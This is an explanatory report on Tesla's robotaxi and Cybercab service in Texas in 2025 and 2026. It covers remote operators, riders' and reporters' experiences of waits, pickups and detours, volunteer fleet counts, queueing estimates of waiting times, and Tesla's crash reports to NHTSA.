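Munchen concedes that the five crashes don't disqualify Tesla's system from level 4, and he is right. Level 4 requires the car to reach a safe stop by itself, so a car that halts safely on a dead-end road meets the requirement even if a person then drives it out and the service has not worked very well. In the January report, Tesla stated that the weather was clear and the car was within the conditions its software was designed for. The software still failed to complete the trip on an ordinary street, but level 4 allows it to fail by stopping.

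The system would be at level 2, not level 4, if someone had to watch a car's cameras the whole time and brake whenever the software made a mistake. That person would be supervising the car, even from an office. The crash narratives can't settle whether Tesla works this way, because they describe people who took over after a car had stopped or requested help.

### How many people stood behind each car

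Tesla has not published its number of remote staff per car, which would help show whether they can watch every car continuously. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for about 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Not all of the cars are on the road at once, so each agent covers somewhat fewer active cars than that, but still far too many to watch continuously.

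Tesla had about 20 driverless cars in Austin in early June and could easily have assigned a person to watch each one. By December, Tesla said it had more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, although it didn't say how many were carrying passengers. Watching 1,000 cars one-to-one, day and night, would take more than 4,000 employees working 40 hours a week, so Tesla is unlikely to be watching a fleet of that size this way.

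Electrek reported that chase cars followed Tesla's first driverless rides in January. An employee in a chase car can see the road around the robotaxi directly and reach it within seconds if it stops. These rides met Tesla's definition of unsupervised, but they provide little evidence of how the cars would manage with help only from an office.

Many of the Austin cars still had a human monitor on board into the summer. In May, WIRED reported that fewer than half of Tesla's robotaxis in Texas appeared to be running without one. Fleet counts from early June are consistent with that report.

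The change seems to have been complete by August. Ethan McKanna, the founder of Robotaxi Tracker, told The Verge that two weeks of sightings suggested the whole Austin fleet was now driverless, IT之家 reported on 20 August. The tracker may have missed a few cars with monitors. There is no good evidence that every car in Austin was unsupervised in June.

Some jobs need people on the spot, such as towing one of the Teslas in the crash reports from June. Tesla has disclosed little about its field crews or the staff who answer riders' calls. People other than riders sometimes need to speak to an employee too. Motorhead includes a video that he says shows an Austin police officer talking to a Cybercab's remote operator.

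Remote control matters more for the Cybercab because it has no steering wheel or pedals. An employee who reaches a stuck Model Y can get in and drive it away, but moving a stuck Cybercab requires another way to control it. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Musk said at the meeting on 3 December 2026 that staff currently move stuck vehicles remotely. He added that Tesla planned to sell a few Cybercabs to private owners that month but had not finished the software that would let them recover a stuck car themselves.

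## What riders and reporters experienced

To book a trip, a rider opens Tesla's Robotaxi app and enters a destination inside the service area. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, the rider then reviews an estimated fare and waiting time and confirms. Riders in Austin can't choose between a Model Y and a Cybercab. Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026) reported that the car they get depends on group size and availability.

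Two news agencies tested the service in Texas in the spring of 2026, before most of its growth. For Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026), published on 12 May, Norihiko Shirouzu in Dallas and Sheila Dang in Houston tried to use the cars for ordinary journeys, while Evan Garcia tracked waiting times in Austin. For Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026), published on 10 June, a reporter took ten rides in Austin over several weeks, three of them with a safety monitor in the front seat. Insurance Journal also published the full text as *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Tesla did not respond to either agency's request for comment.

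### Waiting for a car

At 4:55 on a Monday afternoon, the Dallas reporter requested a ride from Southern Methodist University to City Hall, about 5 miles to the south. Tesla's app showed a "high service demand" message, while Uber was offering a car in 8 minutes. He kept trying Tesla's app and got either the same message or a notice that no rides were available nearby. After 36 minutes, it offered him a car 19 minutes away. The drive took almost 35 minutes and ended a 15-minute walk from City Hall, so a journey that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

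In Houston, the other reporter got one ride on a weeknight. When she requested a second, the app offered the same car, 13 minutes away, and later cancelled the booking. She spent half an hour looking for another robotaxi, found none and took an Uber. Tesla had only a few cars in the city at the time.

The Austin test is more informative because the reporter checked on a schedule, eight times a day for three weeks in April, or about 170 times in total. No car was available in 27 percent of the checks. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half of the time, and at least 25 minutes in more than a quarter of the checks. Reuters doesn't say whether the last two figures include the checks when no car was available. If they do, a car was available within 15 minutes about half of the time, but if they don't, that share could have been as low as a quarter. Reuters also doesn't say where in the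 city the reporter checked, and waits can differ a lot between downtown and the edge of the service area.

Babu mentioned waits of more than 30 minutes in the agency's June story on the metro-wide expansion. Those waits probably come from this test and, if so, describe the service before the expansion. Bloomberg's reporter also had frequent long waits in the following weeks, of up to 30 minutes, and at times the app accepted no bookings.

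### Pickups

One of the cars the Bloomberg reporter hailed arrived at a Tesla showroom in June but did not start the trip. Its screen showed red bars and a message to contact support. The remote assistant advised the reporter to hail another car, which was 13 minutes away.

Other cars stopped across the street or several buildings away, even when there was parking in front of the right address. After one ride to a coffee shop, the reporter hailed the same car for the next trip, and it parked out of sight on a different street. When this happens, the passenger has to go and find the car, because there is no human driver to phone them or drive round the block.

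The problem continued into the autumn. The British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson booked two rides in Texas for his newspaper column, and Potter summarised the results in November in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*. The first Cybercab stopped around the corner from the pickup point and stayed there, while its onboard assistant reported that it was already moving. A Tesla representative told Clarkson to cancel and request another.

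### Wrong turns and detours

On another of the Dallas rides, the car failed to make the same left turn four times. The turn was opposite a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs, and the reporter thought the unusual layout had confused the software. Each time, the car drove straight on and circled back around the block with a series of right turns. The reporter described the problem to a remote attendant, and soon afterwards the car made the turn on its fifth attempt. It isn't clear whether the attendant helped.

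A Dallas Tesla enthusiast who posts as TexasTSLA had filmed a similar problem in April. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026) includes his post about a robotaxi that would not turn right on a red light, although it had done so at other lights. He thought a sign had confused it. The driver behind honked four times and then drove around it. In both cases, the car's excessive caution inconvenienced its passenger and the traffic behind.

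The mistake Reggie Overton described on 22 August is harder to explain as caution. Overton, who calls himself a "Tesla Ambassador", was travelling 2.3 miles, and the estimated journey time was 66 minutes, longer than most people would take to walk. *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* (Lambert, 2026) reports that support staff told him it was a bug. The estimate dropped briefly to 16 minutes and then rose to 57, but the route stayed the same. A support representative could see the 57-minute estimate but could not reroute the car, and suggested leaving a review. Overton's group changed the destination, got out and called an Uber. Tesla refunded the fare, though according to Lambert it only responded publicly after the post went viral.

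In September another rider booked a Cybercab from a supermarket in north Austin to the Domain, a shopping district. The trip normally takes about 10 minutes by highway, but this one took 70. Other riders proposed an explanation that this rider accepted, according to *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis in Austin don't use highways such as MoPac and US-183, and riders say the cars also avoid street-level railway crossings. The car therefore drove far south beside a commuter railway until it reached a bridge over the tracks in East Austin.

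The fare was $20, roughly the market rate for the trip. According to Lambert, the app shows the price before booking but not the journey time, so the rider could not have known about the detour until it began. Others pointed out that he could have ended the ride early. If the riders are right about the crossings, Tesla had still not solved the railway problem that Musk described in April and was routing its cars to avoid them.

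### Highways

The lack of highway routes affects far more trips than any single software error, because Austin's fastest routes often follow highways. It also partly explains the bad journey in Dallas, where the car took surface streets instead of North Central Expressway, the main road to downtown.

Tesla's first freeway rides in Austin had an employee behind the wheel, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Austin Robotaxi Rides to Freeways* (2025). In the spring of 2026, a video showed a robotaxi carrying a passenger on a Dallas highway with no employee aboard. The car missed its exit and then tried to pull over in fast-moving traffic, according to *Issue 406* (2026) of Tesletter, a newsletter for Tesla enthusiasts. That may be why highway trips without an employee remained rare. A car in difficulty can usually stop on a city street without much danger, but stopping on a highway can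 cause a serious crash, so a level 4 system needs a safer way to end the trip there.

Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Freeway Access May Be Coming to Texas Cities* (2026) relayed unverified reports in mid-August from a Tesla sales representative and a second employee that freeway access was coming soon. A month later, the rider going to the Domain still had to take the longer route.

Tesla does not appear to have added highway routes since. On 2 December, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla was extending the Austin service area to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, but mentioned no change on highways. Most people who drive from those suburbs to central Austin take a highway. If the cars still can't use highways, the larger area will be of limited use for such trips, even though the app accepts them.

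In August 2025 Musk said Waymo's combination of sensors was the reason "Waymos can't drive on highways". Waymo began offering freeway trips to some riders a few months later, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025).

### Drop-offs

The Dallas reporter's trip to City Hall ended in a parking lot. When he pressed the car's support button, an agent told him that the area around City Hall was "restricted" and said, "We're still in the beta version." But the area was inside the service map that Tesla had posted in April.

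He then booked rides to two other places downtown, and both times the app showed in advance that the drop-off point was about 15 minutes' walk from where he wanted to go. On the trip to a farmers' market, the car left him on the opposite side of a freeway, and the suggested walking route went under overpasses that were strewn with trash and smelled of urine. All three of his downtown destinations had the same problem, so there was probably a restriction on where the cars could stop. Tesla's published map did not reliably show where a passenger could get out.

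In Austin, the Bloomberg reporter's ride to the coffee shop ended in an alley, where the car briefly blocked a truck. Insurance Journal also reprints a complaint from a rider who had to walk a quarter of a mile in April, even though a monitor was in the car. On the way, the rider saw a Waymo drop someone off at the right place. TexasTSLA, who has owned four Teslas, logged drop-offs that were blocks and sometimes miles from the destination.

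Stopping is difficult because the car needs a space that is legal, safe and close to the door, and a busy street may have none. A human driver will often double-park for ten seconds, but a car whose software isn't allowed to do that has to go further or keep looking.

Clarkson's second Cybercab drove past his destination, with a message that it was searching for a safe place to pull over, and passed several spots that seemed fine to him. He also wrote that the car had run red lights and braked hard for obstacles that weren't there. Those allegations are much more serious than a long walk, but no video or independent account supports them, and Clarkson is an entertainer who often exaggerates in his reviews. Still, his alarm is easy to understand, because he was a passenger in a car with no steering wheel or pedals.

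### What satisfied riders liked

Low fares are the service's best-documented attraction, although the good data come from California, where Tesla's cars have human drivers. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, ran more than 94,000 simulated ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2025. Molla reported for Sherwood News that the average Tesla fare was $8.17, about half what Uber, Lyft or Waymo charged for comparable routes. Tesla's average wait was almost 16 minutes, compared with three to six for the others. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) covered the same study.

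Saving $8 in return for ten more minutes is a reasonable bargain for someone who isn't in a hurry. It is less certain whether Austin riders still got that bargain a year later. The $20 fare for the trip to the Domain was not a bargain, but one fare isn't enough to tell.

Passengers have also praised the driving. Motor Trend's *SMOOTH BUT GLITCHY* (2025) reviewed seven rides the magazine took in Austin that year. Cathie Wood, whose firm ARK Invest is a prominent Tesla backer, called her ride in June 2026 "remarkable", although she added that Tesla got a $75 ticket because of it.

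On 4 September, a well-known Tesla enthusiast who posts as Whole Mars Catalog called a Cybercab while finishing a meal in Austin, and it had arrived by the time he walked out, according to Basenor's *Cybercab at Launch* (2026). Ten days later, he described waits as "not too bad" after the launch-week rush, but thought Tesla still needed more cars to bring them down to 5 to 10 minutes consistently, according to Basenor's *Cybercab Wait Times and UX* (2026).

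Many of the people who praised the service had an interest in its success. Fortune (2025) reported that the riders at the June 2025 launch were mostly Tesla-friendly influencers who had travelled to Austin for it. But some of the harshest complaints came from Tesla supporters, including Overton and TexasTSLA. They had no obvious reason to make the service look bad, so their accounts are more credible than similar ones from the company's critics would be.

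### How typical these trips were

The individual complaints don't show how often trips go wrong, because people post about a 70-minute detour but not an uneventful ride home, and Electrek, where Lambert writes, looks for failures. Tesla had reported 10 million miles by December. If passengers were aboard for half of that distance and the average trip was 10 miles, the cars had completed about 500,000 trips. Even if only one in 1,000 went badly, people would have had about 500 bad trips to post about.

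The reporters' tests are better evidence because nobody chose those rides for their outcome, but they are very small. One failure to start in about ten rides is compatible with a true failure rate below 1 percent or above 40 percent. The tests are more convincing where the same fault recurred, as with the drop-offs in downtown Dallas, or where different people independently described the same problem. So far, that is true of drop-offs in the wrong place but not of running red lights.

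Waiting times are easier to measure, because anyone can check the app without taking a ride. Robotaxi Tracker automatically requested estimates from fixed points around the Austin service area. It counted a car as available only if the app returned a waiting time in minutes, according to its *Methodology*. In February 2026, Electrek put availability in Austin at 19 percent, a figure that probably comes from the tracker. Conditions changed quickly from week to week. Robotaxi Tracker's *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Apr 10, 2026)* reported an improvement in Austin, and earlier updates described a sharp rebound and a week when Austin was the most constrained market.

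Reuters found a car in 73 percent of its April checks. Availability may well have improved that much since February, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the tracker's, which came from fixed points spread across the area. The Reuters reporter may have checked mostly from places where cars were common.

By late May, Robotaxi Tracker had stopped collecting Tesla's waiting times because the provider was blocking data collection, according to a notice on its *Live wait times* page. This left Austin without its best independent measure of waits just before Tesla opened the whole service area to driverless cars, and nobody seems to have published a comparable series since.

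The evidence from after June is mostly anecdotal, and the accounts conflict. In early July, Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi in Texas* (2026) reported that riders still often couldn't get a car when they wanted one. It took this as a sign of the service's popularity, but with so few cars, even modest demand would have caused a shortage. Whole Mars Catalog's remarks suggest that waits were shorter by mid-September. The fleet has grown a great deal since then, which should have helped, but Tesla has not released waiting times to confirm it.

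## Why a few cars in a large area mean long waits

A rider waits for a car to become free, then for that car to reach the pickup point. Both waits depend on how many cars are working, and Tesla did not publish that number. Outside counts of its Texas robotaxis in late May and June 2026 range from 14 to 59, mainly because they measure different things.

### What each fleet count measures

Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to operate automated vehicles commercially in Texas, and the public can look up companies online, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV, 2026). Companies must also disclose how many vehicles they operate. The first figures were 42 for Tesla and 577 for Waymo (Insurance Journal, 2026). Two smaller developers, Avride and Nuro, also had more vehicles than Tesla, with 317 and 47, according to EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings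 Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026).

These figures cover the whole state, and some registered cars may be parked. Waymo's cars were spread over four cities, with 300 in Austin, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). Waymo had almost 14 times as many cars as Tesla in Texas, but perhaps eight times as many in Austin, where Tesla had most of its cars. By 9 June, Tesla's total had risen to 59 across Austin, Dallas and Houston, and Waymo's to more than 600, according to the Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal.

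Babu's figure of roughly 50 Teslas, from a presentation by Austin officials, covers only the city. It is inconsistent with 42 for the whole state if both describe the same cars at the same time. The officials were probably using rounded or older numbers, since they put Waymo at "more than 250" after Waymo had given Axios a figure of 300.

Robotaxi Tracker counts cars that people have recently seen giving rides, which is more useful to someone waiting for one. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows* reported that the tracker counted 20 Teslas running without a monitor in the seven days to 26 May: 14 in Austin, 3 in Dallas and 3 in Houston. A week later, Electrek's article on the metro-wide expansion put all 20 in Austin, but its next paragraph gave the Austin count as "roughly 14". 刘 also put all 20 in Austin. The widely repeated figure of about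 20 driverless cars in Austin is therefore probably too high, and 14 is the better estimate.

The number of active cars also depends on the period counted. Carscoops reported the tracker's figures for 30 days instead of seven, which showed 92 cars, 52 of them in the Bay Area and 33 of the total running unsupervised. That leaves about 40 cars that gave rides in Texas during the month, close to the 42 Tesla had registered with the state, so the official and volunteer counts roughly agree. Only 25 of the Texas cars gave rides in the last week, 20 of them without a monitor.

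By mid-June, the tracker listed 26 active cars in Texas, one more than in late May, although Tesla had registered 17 more in the meantime. Only 14 of the 26 ran without a monitor, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*. The article doesn't break down those 14 by city, but Dallas and Houston had ten active cars between them, so Austin must have had between 4 and 14 driverless cars.

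### Was the fleet shrinking?

On a like-for-like count, the driverless fleet grew slightly between late April and late May, from about 17 active cars to 20. Electrek reported that it was shrinking because it compared the 20 with an April count of 25, which included every driverless car anyone had ever seen rather than only those active in the previous week.

The evidence of a fall after mid-May is better. The tracker showed 39 driverless cars on 13 May, 27 of them in Austin, according to CleanTechnica. The drop from 39 to 20 in late May suggests that Tesla had withdrawn almost half of them. But Sherwood News' *The number of Tesla Robotaxis on the road has been going down* describes a smaller decline over a month, from about 40 to about 30, and the lower number is close to Carscoops' 30-day figure of 33. If the 39 was also a 30-day count, the driverless fleet had shrunk by about 15 percent,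 from 39 to 33.

Tesla also took most of its Bay Area cars off the road that spring. 刘 reports that it withdrew 158 cars with monitors there, but gives no source. In the tracker's figures in Electrek, the drop was smaller, from 107 active cars in April to 9 in late May. Those cars had human drivers and were in another state, so their withdrawal had no direct effect on waits in Austin, but it accounts for most of the drop in Tesla's total active fleet, from 165 cars to 34.

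### How volunteers count the cars

Ethan McKanna, who created the tracker, is an engineering student at Texas A&M University, according to Landymore's *The Number of Robotaxis Tesla Is Actually Running Will Make You Snort*. Anyone who spots a robotaxi can submit its number plate with at least one photo. Administrators check the plate and look for duplicates before adding the car. Riders can also log trips, with a screenshot as proof. Each approved sighting or trip updates the car's last-seen date.

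The weekly count relies on volunteers logging rides, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. It leaves out any robotaxi that no volunteer comes across that week, and Robotaxi Tracker warns that its figures may be far below the real fleet size. With only 14 cars in a city, missing three would make a large difference. The fleet can also appear to shrink because enthusiasts have lost interest in logging rides. A cumulative count can be too high because it still includes cars that Tesla has retired.

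It is also unclear how the site decides that a car is unsupervised. Its *Methodology* lists the details it keeps for each car, such as the plate, colour and service area, but not whether an employee was aboard. A car could have an employee monitoring it one day and not the next. The site's figures imply 5 active cars with monitors in Texas in late May and 12 in mid-June, and some of that difference may come from how the cars were counted.

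When the site could still collect waiting times from Tesla's app, it used them to make a separate estimate of the active fleet. It converted each time into a distance by assuming a speed and allowing for indirect roads, then worked out how few cars could produce that pattern of waits. If the app overstated the waits, the estimate was too low.

A six-minute wait could mean that an idle car is six minutes away, or that a car will finish its current ride in four minutes and then drive for two. The calculations below treat these cases separately, starting with the idle car.

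### How far away the nearest idle car is

If *n* idle cars are at random points in an area *A*, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is 0.5 × √(*A*/*n*). A circle of radius *r* around the rider covers a share π*r*²/*A* of the area, so the chance that it contains no cars is about e^(−π*r*²*n*/*A*). Integrating that chance over all values of *r* gives the average distance.

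Electrek reported in March that the service area was roughly 245 square miles, which is nearly 80 percent of Austin's land area according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla expands unsupervised Robotaxi reach to entire Austin region*. That figure was probably still correct in June, since Bloomberg described Elluswamy's post as opening "the entire Austin geofence" to driverless cars, not as enlarging it.

With 20 idle cars in 245 square miles, the nearest is on average 1.75 miles from a rider, compared with 3.9 miles if there are only four. The table shows how many minutes the car takes to reach the rider, assuming that it averages 20 mph and that its route by road is 1.3 times as long as the straight line. Both figures are illustrative, not measurements of Tesla's cars.

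| Idle cars | 245 square miles | 490 square miles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 22 | 31 |

Because of the square root, doubling the area or halving the number of idle cars lengthens the average drive by 41 percent, and Tesla would need four times as many idle cars to halve the drive.

Waymo's 300 cars in Austin served riders across 130 square miles. If nine out of ten were busy or charging, the nearest idle car would be about four minutes away on the same assumptions. With Tesla's 14 driverless cars, the nearest would be about eight minutes away even if all of them were idle.

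In April, Reuters found waits of more than 15 minutes in Austin about half of the time, although Tesla had more than 40 cars there. If all of them had been idle, the nearest would have been about five minutes away. The formula gives waits of more than 15 minutes only when four or fewer cars are idle, so most of the fleet was probably either off the road or carrying other passengers.

### What happens when every car is busy

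If each trip occupies a car for 30 minutes, including the drive to the rider, 20 cars can complete at most 40 trips an hour. Riders can still have to wait for a free car when there are fewer than 40 requests an hour, because requests come in at irregular intervals and a car's idle time at four o'clock can't be used to serve the rush at five.

Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the mathematics for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. His Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new request finds every car busy. With *c* cars, of which *a* are busy on average, the probability is *T*/(*S* + *T*). *S* is the sum of *a*^*k*/*k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1, and *T* is (*a*^*c*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*). Dividing the probability by the spare capacity, in trips per hour, gives the average wait for a car to become free, in hours.

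At 30 requests an hour, all 20 cars are busy 16 percent of the time, and the fleet could handle 10 more trips an hour. The average wait for a car to become free is 0.16/10 of an hour, or about one minute. At 36 requests an hour, all the cars are busy 55 percent of the time and the spare capacity falls to 4 trips an hour, so the wait is about 8 minutes. At 39 requests, they are all busy 87 percent of the time with capacity for only one more trip an hour, and the wait is about 52 minutes. Going from 36 to 39 requests, an 8 percent increase, makes the wait more than six times as long. These waits don't include the car's drive to the rider.

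A larger fleet handles irregular demand much better. If Tesla had 200 cars and 360 requests an hour, each car would be as busy as in the example with 36 requests, but the average wait for a free one would be about 10 seconds. This supports a remark 刘 quotes from Wang Haojun, Pony.ai's finance chief. He said that with more cars in an area, waits are shorter, cars drive less without passengers, and more of the people who open the app book a ride. With Tesla's small fleet, either each car had to be idle for much of the day or riders had to wait.

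### Why a larger area also uses up cars

Distance and queueing affect each other, so real waits are longer than either calculation suggests. At 36 requests an hour, an average of 18 of the 20 cars are busy. In a 245-square-mile area, the two idle cars would be about 22 minutes from a typical rider. That drive would leave only 8 of the 30 minutes assumed per trip for the ride itself, so trips would take longer than assumed and fewer cars would be free.

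Waits also lengthen when the area grows. If doubling it lengthens the average pickup drive from 7 minutes to 10, each trip occupies a car for 33 minutes instead of 30. The 20 cars can then complete about 36.4 trips an hour instead of 40. With demand unchanged at 36 requests an hour, the average wait for a free car rises from 8 minutes to more than two and a half hours. Longer rides across the larger area would reduce capacity further.

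Real riders give up and call an Uber rather than wait that long, and an app can refuse bookings when cars are scarce. Tesla's app may be doing this when it shows its "high service demand" message. The Erlang formula assumes that everyone waits. When some riders give up or are turned away, those who do get a car wait less than the formula predicts.

Other omissions make the results too optimistic. Cars need charging and cleaning, so some of the fleet is always out of service. On the April earnings call, Musk said the robotaxis were using Tesla's existing charging stations and service centres and would eventually need dedicated sites. Bloomberg later reported that Tesla had filed plans to add a car wash and charging stations for robotaxis at a service centre in Austin. Until such sites are common, a car may have to drive a long way to reach one. The distance formula also slightly underestimates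 how far a car must drive to reach riders near the edge of the area, because they have cars on only one side.

Clustered demand could make waits shorter or longer than the formula suggests. If most requests come from downtown and Tesla keeps idle cars there, people downtown wait less and people in the suburbs wait more. If several hundred people want to leave a concert at once, 20 cars are too few wherever they are parked. Traffic also affects waits, because 20 mph may be too fast for rush hour and too slow for a clear suburban road at night.

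### What the June expansion did to waits

CleanTechnica and Electrek both expected the 3 June expansion to lengthen waits. That follows from the calculations if the whole service area grew and the fleet didn't. Tesla North wrote that the operating zone had more than doubled, which would make pickup drives at least 41 percent longer.

But if only the driverless area grew, as seems more likely, the effect depended on where a rider was. Before June, riders in the outer part of the geofence could get only a car with a monitor, but afterwards they could get any car in the fleet. Riders in South Austin could already get both kinds, and now had to share the driverless ones with the rest of the city.

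A rough estimate based on the tracker's figures for late May assumes that Austin had 14 driverless cars and 5 with monitors, that all were idle, and that the driverless area covered 120 square miles before the expansion. Under the same assumptions about speed and roads, the expansion would have shortened the average drive to a rider in the outer area from about 14 minutes to 7 and lengthened it in the inner area from about 5 minutes to 7. Waits probably became more equal across the city, to the benefit of many riders.

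The gain comes from letting every car serve every rider, and Tesla can get it only once. If Tesla later expands the outer boundary without adding cars, the same cars will be spread more thinly. To keep the average drive to a pickup the same, the number of idle cars has to grow in proportion to the area.

### Why Tesla kept the fleet small

Musk told investors in April that "the limiting factor for expansion is really rigorous validation," according to Alvarez's (2026) *FULL TRANSCRIPT*. He said Tesla wanted to expand the service without a single accident or injury, and he was also waiting for version 15 of the software.

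On the same call, a shareholder asked why Tesla didn't deploy thousands of cars to validate the system faster. Elluswamy replied that Tesla was enlarging its test fleet and getting safety data from customers' cars, which had driven almost 10 billion miles with FSD. He added that before Tesla could run many more robotaxis, it still had to stop them from getting stuck and blocking intersections, or dropping people off in slightly wrong places.

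This is a sensible reason for caution, but data from customers' cars can't fully replace data from driverless trips. When an owner's car hesitates at a junction, the owner takes over, and Tesla doesn't find out how long the car would have stayed there. Tesla can learn that only from cars without a driver, and a small fleet collects such cases slowly.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, told Bloomberg that the small scale showed Tesla was "clearly not confident" in the reliability of its technology. Tesla said something similar, though Musk had been much more confident the year before. According to Electrek, he had promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025, then cut the target to about 60. In June 2026, Tesla had just under 60 cars registered in all of Texas. Its Cybercabs did not launch in Austin until September, The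 Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

The need to validate the software explains the small fleet better than it explains the larger service area. Opening more streets to the same few cars does make sense as a test, because it tries the software at new junctions while keeping total mileage, and so the likely number of crashes, low. The expansion may also have been a way to show investors progress. Joann Muller, transportation correspondent at Axios, suggested that motive for the April launches in Dallas and Houston, which came days before Tesla's quarterly results.

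A larger geofence requires no additional vehicles, which is why Electrek describes it as free. But each car has to drive further to pickups, so it completes fewer trips in a day, and Tesla earns nothing during those drives.

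## What the crash record shows

Munchen counts 43 robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026. In 24 of them, all since May 2026, the car had no employee on board. He lists three crashes with injuries and mentions no deaths.

### How a crash gets into NHTSA's files

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect six days before Tesla opened the service, so the same rules cover every robotaxi crash so far. The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can count as involved without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide.

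Tesla's deadline for reporting a crash depends on how severe it is. The company has five days if the crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. It has until the 15th of the following month to report less severe crashes if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. It must also report some crashes with less damage, including those in which the robotaxi was the only vehicle, so it has to report a scrape against a pole even if the repair costs $200. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

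The reporting rules are looser for level 2 systems, such as the FSD that owners use. Companies have to report a level 2 crash only if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. The level 2 files therefore leave out nearly all minor crashes.

NHTSA publishes crash reports monthly, about a month behind. If a robotaxi dented another car on 1 September 2026, Tesla had until 15 October to report it, and the public could read about it on 16 November, eleven weeks after the crash.

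NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that first reports may be incomplete because companies have to file them before verifying what happened. Companies must update a report if they learn something new, but they don't have to look for new information. One crash can also produce several reports. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how far their cars have driven, so every published crash rate combines NHTSA's counts with a mileage figure from another source.

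A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. In February 2026, EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* reported that Tesla had withheld all of its narratives, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro all described their crashes in detail.

Tesla's redactions hid important details about at least one crash. In March, Electrek could report only that a Model Y had hit a fixed object at 9 mph in January with the automated system engaged. When Tesla stopped redacting its robotaxi narratives in May, the public learned that a remote operator had been driving that car. Tesla still withholds some narratives. AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese report on NHTSA's November data, found four redacted narratives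 about Cybercabs with test drivers.

### Crashes with a monitor on board

Tesla had reported seven crashes by the end of September 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports another Robotaxi crash, even with supervisor*. The total rose to nine by the end of November and 14 by mid-January. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* cites 17 crashes through March, all with a monitor in the car, and Munchen puts the final number of crashes with monitors at 19.

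The monthly crash counts are too small to show much about whether the cars were improving. Electrek saw signs of improvement after one crash in October and one in November, but five more followed in December and January. The next monthly release contained only one crash, but an ice storm had shut the service down for several days.

Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists the crashes of 2025. Those in September included collisions with a cyclist, with an animal at 27 mph and with a fixed object in a parking lot, and one while the car was reversing at 6 mph. Autoblog's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces Fresh Safety Concerns After 5 New Crashes* describes the next five. Two cars reversed into objects at 1 and 2 mph, one collided with a heavy truck at 4 mph, and one was stopped when it and a bus collided. The fifth hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight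 ahead. This crash is the most worrying of the five because there was no other driver to blame and the speed was high enough to hurt someone.

Tesla's system was wholly or partly at fault in 6 of the 17 crashes, according to the post that Basenor relays. NHTSA's files have no entry for fault, so whoever made the count must have judged it from the crash descriptions. Six looks like a minimum, because the 2025 list and the January reports contain six collisions with fixed objects, two of them with a remote operator driving, and the collision at 6 mph in reverse.

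Two of the crashes with monitors aboard caused injuries, both minor. The fence crash of July 2025 hurt the monitor. In the other, somebody went to hospital, but Tesla's original report didn't mention it. Tesla added the injuries and the hospital visit in December, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla's Robotaxis Have Had 14 Crashes In Less Than a Year*. EVXL dates the crash that led to the hospital visit to July, while CBS News lists one injury crash in July and one in October.

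### Crashes without a monitor

Munchen finds no driverless crashes between 22 January, when the rides began, and the end of April, then three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. His total of 43 crashes, with and without monitors, agrees with Electrek's tally of more than 40, cited in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

The split between driverless and monitored crashes is less certain than the total. Sorting the reports by operator type alone would put the January barricade crash in the driverless group, although a monitor was in the car.

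Public accounts describe only a few of the driverless Model Y crashes, including the Houston crash involving a tree stump. TechRadar's *Tesla Robotaxi crashes into bollards as Cybercab public testing looms* covers another collision from the weeks before the Cybercab's launch, but it is unclear from the headline whether the car had a safety monitor.

The Cybercab had eight crashes on file by mid-November. Four of them happened in driverless service in Austin, none at more than 5 mph. Loynds describes the circumstances of four crashes, probably these same four, since Tesla redacted the narratives of the others. One Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph, and another crossed a pavement and drove off the kerb at 3 mph. In the other two crashes, another vehicle hit the Cybercab, once in a parking lot and once from behind in traffic.

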